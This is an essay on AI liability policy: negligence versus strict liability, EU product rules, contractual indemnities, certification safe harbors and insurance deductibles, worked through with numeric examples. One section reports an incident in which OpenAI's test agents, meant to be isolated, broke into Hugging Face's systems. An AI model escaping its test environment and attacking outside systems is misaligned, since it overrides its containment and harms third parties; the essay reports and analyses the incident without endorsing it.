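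Defenders of strict liability can limit it to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software is harder to classify because it helps both attackers and defenders. Negligence doesn't require this classification, and it can still make developers liable for careless security. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that those who keep anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

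A developer that pays for all the harm it does but collects only part of the benefit will also do too little. This is Ramakrishnan's most general objection to strict liability, and the deployment model shows when it is decisive. Let e be the benefit per million users, in $m, that the developer cannot collect. The best scope is then B + e − h. Strict liability produces a scope of B − h, which is too small by e, while perfectly applied negligence produces B, which is too large by h − e. Missing the best scope by d million users costs d²/2, so strict liability gives the better result when e is less than half of h, and negligence does when e is more than half.

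With h at 4, the two rules are equally good when each million users bring $2m of uncollected benefit. Nobody has good figures for h or for the uncollected benefit. Both presumably vary a great deal between a medical assistant and a model that can write malicious software, which is a reason to prefer different rules for different uses.

Shavell would pair strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. In the model, a payment of e per million users would produce the right scope. Weil likewise suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could set such payments sensibly for a technology with so many uses. Also, even with a general subsidy, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused an answer would have a reason to make its model refuse a useful question about medicine doses.

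Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation partly because he feared that differing liability rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium risked leaving a regulatory vacuum. Liability has the advantage that much of its cost depends on harm occurring, so a developer whose critics turn out to be wrong pays little in damages.

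Some losses stay in U under both rules. American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If a company's AI sales agent defrauds a customer because the company was careless in building it, Ramakrishnan concludes that existing negligence law gives the customer no remedy. The customer cannot sue the agent for fraud either, because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement*'s rule for abnormally dangerous activities would not help, because it covers only physical harm. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to guard against AI agents doing things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

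### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, but free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A developer whose model does harm without being defective owes nothing under the directive, so the directive leaves some residual risk with the people harmed.

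The previous directive, from 1985, let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items at €70m or more. The new directive drops this option and bars contracts and national laws from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. It also requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link when the claimant has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which eases the causation problem described above.

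Among other defenses, manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may remove this defense. It could protect a developer in the cases that trouble Weil, where a model behaves in ways nobody could have foreseen. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by software updates, or by a failure to supply necessary safety updates, for as long as they control those updates.

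Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, only individuals can claim, for death, injury including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. Companies have to rely on contracts and national liability law. In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and would have created a presumption linking a developer's fault to its system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

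### Moving liability by contract

Developers, deployers (businesses that build on developers' models) and users can divide liability among themselves by contract. A contract may limit what one side can claim from the other, or include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the other side for certain losses. Some developers, including Anthropic, promise to indemnify business customers against certain claims. Contracts can also shift costs from developers to customers.

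Suppose a bank uses a developer's model and agrees to indemnify the developer. A stranger suffers a $10m loss, sues the developer and wins. The developer pays and recovers the money from the bank, so its retained layer is zero. The developer still has some incentive to make the model safer if the bank can judge the risk, because the bank will pay less for a more dangerous model, just as an insurer that prices by risk would charge more to cover it.

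This depends on how well customers know the product. Shavell's example is a town whose diners know the average risk of food poisoning but cannot tell which restaurants are safer. A cleaner restaurant can't charge more, so without liability no restaurant has a reason to be cleaner. Weil and Arnold think that disclosure rules and outside evaluations would help AI companies and their customers write better contracts, and they would give both sides wide freedom to set the terms.

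They make an exception for harm to third parties. The stranger in the example never agreed to the bank's indemnity, so she can still sue the developer, which has to bear the loss if the bank fails. She also had no chance to negotiate for a safer model or a lower price. The companies can agree by contract which of them finally pays her, but whether she is paid at all has to be settled by law.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

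In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack and published a technical report on the incident in August. The test was supposed to be isolated from the outside world, so Hugging Face had no part in it. The table shows how each rule would probably apply if Hugging Face sought compensation from OpenAI.

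| Rule | Would OpenAI pay? |
|---|---|
| Negligence (US) | Only if it failed to contain the agents with reasonable care, and if the court recognized a duty covering the kind of loss |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity (US) | Even if it was careful, but only if the court put such tests in that class, and only for physical harm |
| Product liability (US) | Probably not, since it was testing the agents rather than selling or distributing them |
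| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | No, since Hugging Face is a company |

The kind of loss may matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability. A company that suffers an intrusion typically pays to investigate it, repair systems and reassure customers. Courts may treat much of this cost as purely financial loss, in which case Hugging Face could bear it even if it proved that OpenAI was careless. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would help Hugging Face if courts applied it to agents in testing, because breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has made any claim against OpenAI.

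## Liability caps and safe harbors for developers who comply

Under negligence law, a developer learns what a court considers reasonable care only after an accident. A safe harbor settles part of that question in advance, through a published standard or an audit. It also shifts some of the residual risk to victims, and how much depends on the kind of protection.

### Four degrees of protection

The weakest protection treats compliance as evidence of care. American courts already do this in most negligence cases. A defendant can point to the rules it followed, but the jury can still decide that it should have done more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though few owners supplied radios at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper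 on frontier AI, argues that courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice. Voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may therefore already influence courts' decisions.

A rebuttable presumption goes further, because the court assumes that a compliant developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. A victim who alleges negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption adds little unless the law demands stronger evidence to overturn it or juries defer to it. A cap limits the award without changing what the victim must prove, while full immunity ends the case.

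The earlier $3m safeguard left a 6% chance of a $100m loss, a residual risk of $6m. Suppose a standard requires that safeguard, and a solvent, uninsured developer installs it. A second safeguard, which the standard omits, would cost $1m and cut the probability to 4%, preventing $2m of expected harm. The table uses invented win rates for victims, 60% when compliance is only evidence in the developer's favor and 30% when it creates a presumption in the developer's favor. It also assumes that a $20m cap doesn't change the 60% rate.

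| Protection for a compliant developer | Developer pays | Uncharged | θ | Gain from second safeguard | Installs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with strict liability | $6m | 0 | 1 | $2m | Yes |
| Compliance as evidence | $3.6m | $2.4m | 0.6 | $1.2m | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption | $1.8m | $4.2m | 0.3 | $0.6m | No |
| Cap of $20m | $0.72m | $5.28m | 0.12 | $0.24m | No |
| Full immunity | 0 | $6m | 0 | 0 | No |

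How the cap compares with the presumption depends on its size. A $60m cap would give a θ of 0.36, making it the weaker shield. A cap has no effect on losses below it but greatly reduces liability for a catastrophe, which is why the Price-Anderson Act's cap for nuclear operators matters mainly in the worst accidents.

The table also assumes that the second safeguard doesn't affect victims' chances of winning, as when nobody outside the company knows about it. If a jury learned that the developer had left it out, thought this careless and assumed that it caused the loss, installing the safeguard could spare the developer the whole payment. Even when victims must overcome a presumption in the developer's favor, avoiding that payment would be worth $1.8m, more than the safeguard costs. A presumption therefore weakens the developer's incentive to install the safeguard much less when victims can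 obtain its internal records.

### Why economists combine standards with liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety rules that apply before an accident with liability that follows one. Liability has an advantage because firms usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does. But it has little effect on firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause or that victims are unlikely to sue, so rules are more useful there. Shavell concluded that the two often work best together.

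Suppose a small developer could cause a $100m loss and a large one a $300m loss. Some victims never sue, so θ is 0.7 for both. A filter costs each developer $3m and cuts the probability of the loss by four percentage points. Round-the-clock monitoring costs each $4m and cuts the probability by another two points. The filter is worth its cost at both developers, but monitoring is worth it only at the large one, where it prevents $6m of expected harm. The regulator cannot tell the developers apart, so it must set one standard for both.

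| Policy | Small developer installs | Large developer installs | Harm prevented, less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Neither | Both | $11m |
| Filter required, immunity for compliance | Filter | Filter | $10m |
| Both required, immunity for compliance | Both | Both | $10m |
| Filter required, liability kept | Filter | Both | $12m |

A safety requirement can make a small developer install a filter it would not have bought under liability alone. Liability can then lead a large developer to add monitoring that would be wasteful to require of everyone. Shavell argued that compliance should not fully protect a firm from liability, because if it did, no firm would do more than the rules require, even though some should.

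*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) models firms that don't know how a court will judge their care. Under negligence alone, such firms may take too little care or too much. A minimum standard can correct for too little care, and regulators should set it below the ideal level when liability also applies. Publishing a standard can thus make the law more predictable without granting immunity.

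These results hold only if liability is strong enough to change what developers do. If θ in the example fell below two-thirds, the large developer would skip the monitoring, and keeping liability would achieve no more than immunity does. The case for a shield rests partly on the claim that liability is this ineffective for frontier AI.

### The case for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary, and victims could not bring tort suits against a certified developer over its customers' misuse of its models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, when he published the proposal, though he presented the views as his own.

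Ball's proposed shield would probably not protect OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face intrusion, because he writes that the company "could and likely should" be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Developers would also remain subject to consumer protection and civil rights statutes.

His first argument is about legal uncertainty. Liability often depends on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. People use intelligence for everything they do, so Ball finds it hard to say which misuse of an intelligent machine would be unforeseeable. Courts offer little guidance because nearly all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and juries have made very different awards for similar injuries. He argues that uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the insurance market in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day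 care providers and town governments found cover unaffordable or unavailable.

Ball also compares AI with older technologies on which much of the economy depends. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. An electricity company may have to pay for a fire that its badly maintained lines start, but not for crimes its customers commit with electricity. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, also lists Covid vaccines, rocket launches and cell towers among the things covered by liability waivers in the United States.

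The comparison is weaker where a developer can detect misuse. Unlike phone companies, which don't listen to calls, frontier developers already filter requests and monitor accounts, and liability would give them a reason to do it well. The vaccine example also pairs the waiver with the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays the injured. Ball cites an estimate that 85% of the program's money reaches them, a much larger share than in tort cases. A shield without a similar fund would save legal costs by leaving victims uncompensated.

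Ball's third argument is that developers would accept a stricter standard of care because they would get something in return. The certifying bodies could compete and try different methods, and government would not have to write detailed technical rules for a technology that changes every few months.

The deployment model shows what this bargain might cost. If B = 10, harm is $4m per million users and misuse accounts for half of that harm, a fully exposed developer signs up 6 million users, for a net result of $18m. With a shield for misuse, it pays only $2m per million users and signs up 8 million, and the net result falls to $16m. The shield would give the better result if the certifier's standard cut misuse more than an eighth below the level liability would have achieved. But if the product caused $14m of harm per million users, half of it from misuse, the shield would recreate the half-exposed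 case described earlier, in which the developer releases a product that nobody should deploy.

If courts would rarely make developers pay for misuse, as Ramakrishnan expects when a model has merely taught a thief to program, the liability shield takes little from victims. But it also gives developers little reason to seek certification, apart from lower legal bills and less worry.

### Who chooses the certifier

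Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, in which the certifiers are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a developer that pays for harm gains from any cheap way of reducing it, while a shielded developer gains only from doing what earns the shield. A shielded developer would therefore have no reason to buy the unlisted safeguard in the first table.

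Weil's other objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a favorable rating, which pressured the agencies to be lenient. Weil expects the same of IVOs that depend on repeat business. Competition, which Ball counts as a strength, would then lower standards.

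Supporters answer that the government could revoke the license of a lenient certifier. Weil replies that a government with enough expertise to police the certifiers would need them much less. This overstates the problem, because an agency could re-test a sample of certified models, or compare accident rates among certifiers' clients, without being able to write the standards itself. But accident rates would not measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

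Weil also considers Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that has tested electrical products for over a century and now charges manufacturers for it. He thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so manufacturers want a mark that customers trust. But much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on third parties, so Weil would have insurers do the verification, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk.

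Paying auditors differently could also reduce their conflict of interest. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and suggested government grants or pooled funding, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same analysis describes Illinois's SB 315, which the state's legislature passed in spring 2026. That bill has large frontier developers retain their own auditors each year. Pooled funding would not answer Weil's first objection, because even an honest auditor who checks a standard cannot reward a safeguard that the standard leaves out.

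### The law in December 2026

California's SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Governor Newsom had signed it. Weil had written on July 29 that the bill, the first prominent one based on the Fathom model, had failed.

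But the version that the Assembly committee considered on July 1 no longer had a liability shield. An early version gave developers an affirmative defense against suits for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model. An affirmative defense can defeat a claim even if the victim's allegations are true. Legislators reduced the defense to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, then removed that too.

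Under the final text, a developer's audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a suit over harm from its AI. The law does not require audits, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a developer liable. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a legal commentary, describes the quoted phrase as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favor. Courts could already do something close to this, so the law probably changes θ very little.

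An audit may also reveal little about how dangerous a model is. An earlier version of the definition would have had auditors assess whether the system met minimum safety requirements. Legislators narrowed it, and a covered audit now examines the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law.

SB 813 also addresses part of Weil's complaint about payment. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different IVO next time. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state and keep reports for ten years, and bars them from reviewing their own earlier work. Mondaq dates the registration requirement to January 1, 2029, although an executive order moved the registry's opening up to 2027.

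Connecticut gives certification more weight in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 despite a technology trade group's request for a veto. Weil describes the law's pilot program, under which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. How much the program raises the uncharged layer will depend on how much proof judges demand from victims who challenge a certificate.

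Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, and it was still a bill in early December. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Weil says it would require the largest of these developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. The bill would affect state law mainly through preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

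The bill keeps generally applicable state law, which would normally include negligence, but a state statute that created liability for failing to publish a risk assessment might not survive. On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the clause so that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

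Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a liability shield in an essay of November 30. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants mandatory testing and other safety rules to supplement tort liability, with companies that comply remaining liable. He also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal minimum. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise reads the proposal as a floor and notes its opposition to broad preemption. Shavell also favored combining safety rules with liability, though a large company may find this easier to accept than a small rival with less money to pay damages.

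### Medical devices, drugs and data breaches

American law on medical products is a natural comparison because Congress treated devices and drugs differently. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 expressly bar states from adding to federal safety requirements for devices. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure after the doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The Supreme Court ruled that the patient could not argue under state law that the catheter should have been safer, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it through its most demanding review. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each such application.

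Patients can still sue when a manufacturer breaks the FDA's rules. They have difficulty when a device met every rule and later proved dangerous. Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis heart defibrillator wires in 2007 because some had fractured. A federal judge in Minnesota cited *Riegel* in dismissing patients' claims in 2009. Medtronic still agreed in 2010 to pay about $268m to settle suits over the wires, so the shield reduced its exposure but left it well above zero.

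The federal drug statute does not expressly bar state lawsuits over prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost much of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way the label warned about but did not forbid. The Supreme Court let her keep an award of about $6.7m, although the FDA had approved the label. The majority reasoned that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially once patients are using them, and that lawsuits reveal hidden dangers. Manufacturers could also strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

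This reasoning applies well to AI models, which developers update often and whose users keep discovering new behavior. It suggests that a shield is hardest to justify for risks a developer learns about after certification. The case for AI shields is also weaker than for device shields because no AI certifier yet has a review record comparable to the FDA's.

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is closer to the early versions of SB 813. A company that maintains a written cybersecurity program in reasonable conformity with a recognized framework, such as NIST's, has an affirmative defense against tort claims that inadequate security caused a data breach. The company has to prove its compliance, and the defense does not cover claims for breach of contract. When a framework is revised, companies have a year to comply with the new version.

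Several other states have since passed cybersecurity safe harbors, so the design is politically attractive, but there is much less evidence of its effect. Courts appear to have decided few cases on the Ohio defense. Even if breaches fell among companies that adopted cybersecurity programs, that would not show that the law caused the decline, because careful companies are more likely to adopt such programs.

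### Shields that leave part of the exposure

A legislature that wants developers to seek certification can protect them from only some damages. Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law protects compliant companies from punitive damages but leaves them liable for the victim's actual loss. A legislature could also reduce damages by a percentage. If a compliant developer that was otherwise fully exposed had to pay 70% of damages, θ would be 0.7, and the large developer in the two-company example would still install the monitoring, but at 60% it would not. A shield can also cover only the harms that the certifier tested for, so a developer with an approved filter for biological weapons would remain fully liable for cyberattacks.

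Expiry dates limit how long a certificate can protect a developer after the facts have changed. A fixed period is simple, but AI models change quickly. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to the federal proposal's three-year limit on state AI laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The same objection would apply to a three-year certificate. Certificates could instead end when the developer makes a major change. Weil proposes triggers of this kind for insurance policies, including a new frontier training run, a decision to let anyone download the model, and capabilities beyond those already tested. A large rise in users would be a useful additional trigger.

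Utah's 2021 cybersecurity safe harbor offers a precedent for excluding known risks from protection. A company loses its defense if it had actual notice of a threat and failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and the threat then led to the breach. This exclusion restores the incentive to deal with dangers the standard missed.

An exception to the safe harbor for known dangers could make developers reluctant to look for them, a problem Ramakrishnan raises about liability in general. Limiting the exception to risks that a developer knew about and did not report would reduce this reluctance. The developer could then report what it found to a regulator and keep its protection while it worked on a remedy. The protection would need a deadline, perhaps 60 days, because otherwise a developer could report a serious flaw and keep its protection without fixing it. Victims would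 still have to show what the developer knew and when, so the exception would be much easier to enforce if auditors had to record unresolved problems. AB 1405 already requires audit reports to describe remedies for any deficiencies.

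## Deductibles and coinsurance

An insurance policy relieves the developer of part of a loss by contract, as a safe harbor does by law. The contract can leave some of the loss with the developer, which matters most for safety work that the insurer cannot see. Because the premium cannot reflect that work, q is zero for it and the exposure share θ is R/L.

### Why full cover is not the best contract

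*Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys the theory of hidden care that Shavell and Holmström developed in 1979. A simple version uses the earlier model of care, in which spending x lowers the probability p(x) of a loss L, but the customer now pays only R of that loss. The premium doesn't depend on x, so the customer spends until the next dollar of care cuts their own expected loss by a dollar, which happens when −p′(x)R = 1. The ideal level of care satisfies −p′(x)L = 1.

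Setting R equal to L would restore the ideal level of care, but it would leave a risk-averse customer with the risk he wanted to avoid. Parra and Winter show that the best contract always lies between full cover and no cover. If the insurer slightly reduces full cover, the customer bears a very small risk, which hardly bothers him because an accident would otherwise leave him no poorer. He also becomes a little more careful, which reduces expected claims appreciably because the insurer pays for nearly the whole loss. Competition makes the insurer pass the saving on to him in a lower premium, so he prefers the reduced cover.

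Conversely, someone with no insurance gains a lot from the first dollar of cover because a large loss would hurt him badly. That cover makes him slightly less careful, but this costs the insurer almost nothing because the insurer would pay so little of any loss.

These results assume that people can adjust their care in small steps. A developer often has to choose between installing a safeguard and leaving it out, and a small deductible may not affect that choice.

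In the $100m example, the developer buys the $3m safeguard only if R + qI is at least $75m, so with a flat premium it must retain $75m. In general, the retention needed is the cost of the safeguard divided by the fall in probability, which is four percentage points here. A $1m safeguard would require a $25m retention.

If an insurer leaves $75m of the loss with the developer, it can expect the developer to install the safeguard, so it can charge $1.5m to cover the other $25m. The developer then expects to pay $9m, comprising $3m for the safeguard, $4.5m in retained losses and the $1.5m premium, compared with $10m for full cover without the safeguard. Saving that $1m means accepting a 6% chance of losing $75m, which a very risk-averse company might refuse. If the premium moved with risk, a smaller deductible would be enough, such as $50m at a q of 0.5.

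Retentions need to be much larger for rare catastrophes. Suppose a $30m safeguard cuts the chance of a $10bn loss from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50m of expected harm, but with a flat premium the developer would have to retain more than $6bn of the loss to save money by buying it.

### How deductibles and coinsurance differ

A $75m deductible and 75% coinsurance have the same effect on a $100m loss but differ when the loss is larger or smaller. The table gives the amount the developer retains, with θ in brackets for a flat premium.

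| Loss | $75m deductible | 75% coinsurance | $50m deductible, then 50% coinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $10m (1) | $7.5m (0.75) | $10m (1) |
| $100m | $75m (0.75) | $75m (0.75) | $75m (0.75) |
| $500m | $75m (0.15) | $375m (0.75) | $275m (0.55) |
| $2bn | $75m (0.04) | $1.5bn (0.75) | $1.03bn (0.51) |

Once a loss exceeds the deductible, the developer saves nothing by making it smaller, unless it falls below the deductible. Suppose a developer faces a 6% chance of a $300m accident and could spend $2m on a system for withdrawing a faulty model quickly, which would cut the loss to $200m. The system would reduce expected harm by $6m. With the $75m deductible, the developer would pay $75m for the accident with or without the system. The system would cut the developer's expected payment by $4.5m under 75% coinsurance and by $3m under the mixed policy, so the developer would buy it under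 either.

The theoretical case for deductibles is nevertheless strong. Holmström showed that if care affects only the probability of an accident, the best policy is a deductible with full cover above it. In that case the insurer can't tell from the size of a loss how careful the customer was, so making the customer pay more for a larger loss would add to their risk without giving them more reason to prevent the accident.

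If care affects only the size of the loss, the best policy instead covers small losses fully and leaves the customer to bear part of large ones. Parra and Winter give the example of earthquakes, where a homeowner can brace the furniture but cannot prevent the earthquake. They note that real insurers do not fully cover small losses, and conclude only that deductibles work poorly when customers can limit the damage.

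An AI developer's testing before release mainly changes the chance of an accident, while its monitoring and ability to withdraw a model mainly change how far the harm spreads. When a customer can influence both, Holmström's theory allows a deductible with coinsurance above it, as in the last column of the table. His general principle is that the customer should pay most for the outcomes that carelessness makes relatively more likely, which need not be the largest losses. An insurer might therefore set a higher retention for an intrusion through a flaw the developer already knew about than for an equally costly failure that nobody had seen before.

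Deductibles also save money on small claims, which can cost more to check than they are worth. If the deductible applies to each loss, a wider release that causes more accidents costs the developer more. If it applies to the year's total, the developer has full cover after the first $75m of losses, and less reason to slow down for the rest of the year.

Unlike fire insurance, liability insurance involves defending against claims. Danzon argues that the best liability policy may therefore contain no automatic deductible or coinsurance. When the customer pays a large part of the damages, the insurer gains less from a good defense. Suppose that another $3m in legal spending would cut the expected award by $8m. An insurer that bears a quarter of the damages would save only $2m, so it wouldn't spend the $3m. Sharing legal costs in the same proportions solves this, since the insurer would then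 spend $0.75m to save $2m. Large AI developers can also run their own defense, so Danzon's objection probably applies less to them than to surgeons.

### Evidence from health insurance

The best experiment on cost sharing is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran in the United States from 1974 to 1982 and randomly assigned about 2,750 families to health insurance plans. Some received free care, while others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of their bills, up to a yearly limit linked to family income. Spending was about 20% lower in the 25% plan than in the free plan, and about 30% lower in the 95% plan. The average participant's health was much the same across plans, although free care improved blood pressure among poorer patients with hypertension.

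A critique summarized by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, attributes almost all of the fall in hospital use to people who dropped out of the cost-sharing plans. If patients who expected to need a hospital left those plans, the patients who stayed would have cost less to treat regardless of how much they had to pay themselves. The experiment's researchers have disputed this.

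Even taken at face value, the experiment mostly measured ex post moral hazard, meaning the treatment choices of people who already needed it. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is how much it spends cleaning up after an accident. The effect on ex ante care was much weaker, as cost sharing did not noticeably change habits such as smoking. That tells us little about developers, since smokers suffer their own illness whoever pays for treatment.

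### Evidence from car insurance

Car insurance is closer to the AI case because drivers injure other people. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) uses data on every American state and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. In those years many states made liability insurance compulsory, and 16 adopted no-fault systems, under which a driver's own insurer pays for his injuries and the law restricts suits against whoever caused the crash.

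Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia used the new laws much as Cohen and Einav used seat belt laws. They estimated that each percentage point drop in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by 2%, or about 26 deaths a year in an average state, which is consistent with moral hazard.

The direct effect of the laws on deaths was much less clear. It was negative in one version and positive in another, and neither was statistically significant. The 2% estimate is essentially the laws' effect on deaths divided by their effect on uninsured drivers, so uncertainty about the effect on deaths makes the 2% uncertain too. Cohen and Dehejia suggest, as a partial explanation, that people who stayed uninsured illegally may have driven more carefully to avoid being caught.

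Cohen and Dehejia found a larger effect for no-fault laws. Because most states adopted no-fault and compulsory insurance together, they compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. Deaths were about 6% higher under no-fault, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if the effect applied nationally. They kept this estimate in the version published in 2004. Tighter restrictions on lawsuits were associated with more deaths. But the effect was smaller and no longer significant when they looked only at the four-year window around each law's adoption.

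Researchers disagree about whether no-fault car insurance raises fatal accident rates. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Cummins, Phillips and Weiss in which the raw rate was lower in no-fault states than in the others, at 18.6 against 21.9. After they adjusted for differences such as speeding and alcohol, the death rate was 5.5% to 9.9% higher under no-fault, so the conclusion depends on whether the adjustments are right. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001), a RAND study of 1967 to 1989, found no evidence that no-fault laws raised fatal accident rates.

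RAND's 2010 review, *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, found no conclusive evidence that accidents rose under no-fault. It also reports that no-fault states and other states had become similar in how often people filed claims and sued, which would make any difference in driving harder to detect.

*On the Road Again* comes closer to testing the amount of cover rather than whether a driver has any. It found that American states that raised their compulsory minimum cover between 1982 and 2006 tended to have higher traffic death rates. None of these studies tests a deductible. They suggest that reducing drivers' liability probably causes some deaths, but fewer than the 6% estimate implies. Drivers also risk their own lives, so the effect could be larger for a company that faces no such risk.

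### Is a deductible just missing insurance?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers make good regulators, object that a deductible is merely the absence of insurance. The customer is careful about that part of the loss because it is uninsured, just as he would be without a policy. This is correct for a solvent, fully liable developer, whose θ is 1 without insurance and 0.75 with a flat premium and a $75m deductible on a $100m loss.

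Trout lists deductibles and copayments among insurers' tools, and regards limiting moral hazard and regulating customers as largely "two sides of the same coin". He asks whether the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard its coverage creates, compared with liability alone. A deductible reduces that moral hazard, but the insurer has to do something else for the policy to improve on liability alone.

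Such a gain is most likely when liability alone works badly. Suppose the developer has only $25m, so that without insurance it would pay a quarter of the $100m loss. It buys full cover above a $25m deductible, with a q of 0.4. If we ignore the premium's effect on its assets, θ rises from 0.25 to 0.55, compared with 0.4 under the same policy without the deductible. The deductible keeps the incentive the developer already had, and the insured layer adds to it.

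### Matching the retention to the company

A $75m deductible equals about 16 hours of revenue for a developer with $40bn in yearly revenue, but 18 months of revenue for a start-up with $50m. If the start-up cannot pay the full deductible, it does not bear all of the loss that the policy assigns to it.

With a $75m deductible, a risk-neutral company should spend up to $3m on a safeguard that cuts the probability of a larger loss by four percentage points, whatever its revenue. A fixed deductible fails for large developers because their accidents are bigger and the safeguards worth having cost more. A $50m safeguard that cut the probability of a $2bn loss by four percentage points would prevent $80m of expected harm, but the developer would have to retain $1.25bn of that loss to have a financial reason to buy it.

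An insurer or a legislature could instead set the deductible as a percentage of revenue, much as the federal terrorism insurance program sets each insurer's deductible as a percentage of its premiums. At 5%, the large developer would retain $2bn and the start-up $2.5m. The theory supports a larger deductible for the large company, because companies that are less averse to risk need less insurance. But the start-up would now spend at most $100,000 on a safeguard that cut its risk by four percentage points, although its model could do just as much harm. Its insurer would have to make up for this weaker incentive through premiums or by requiring particular safeguards.

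Revenue is also an imperfect basis for setting a deductible, because a developer may raise billions from investors before it sells much, or may give its model away. Setting the deductible at a percentage of revenue or of liquid assets, whichever is larger, would cover developers with large investments but few sales. A developer that gives its model away may have neither, so a rule might also need to count users. Coinsurance adjusts to the size of the loss without a formula like this, but it still needs a cap the company can afford.

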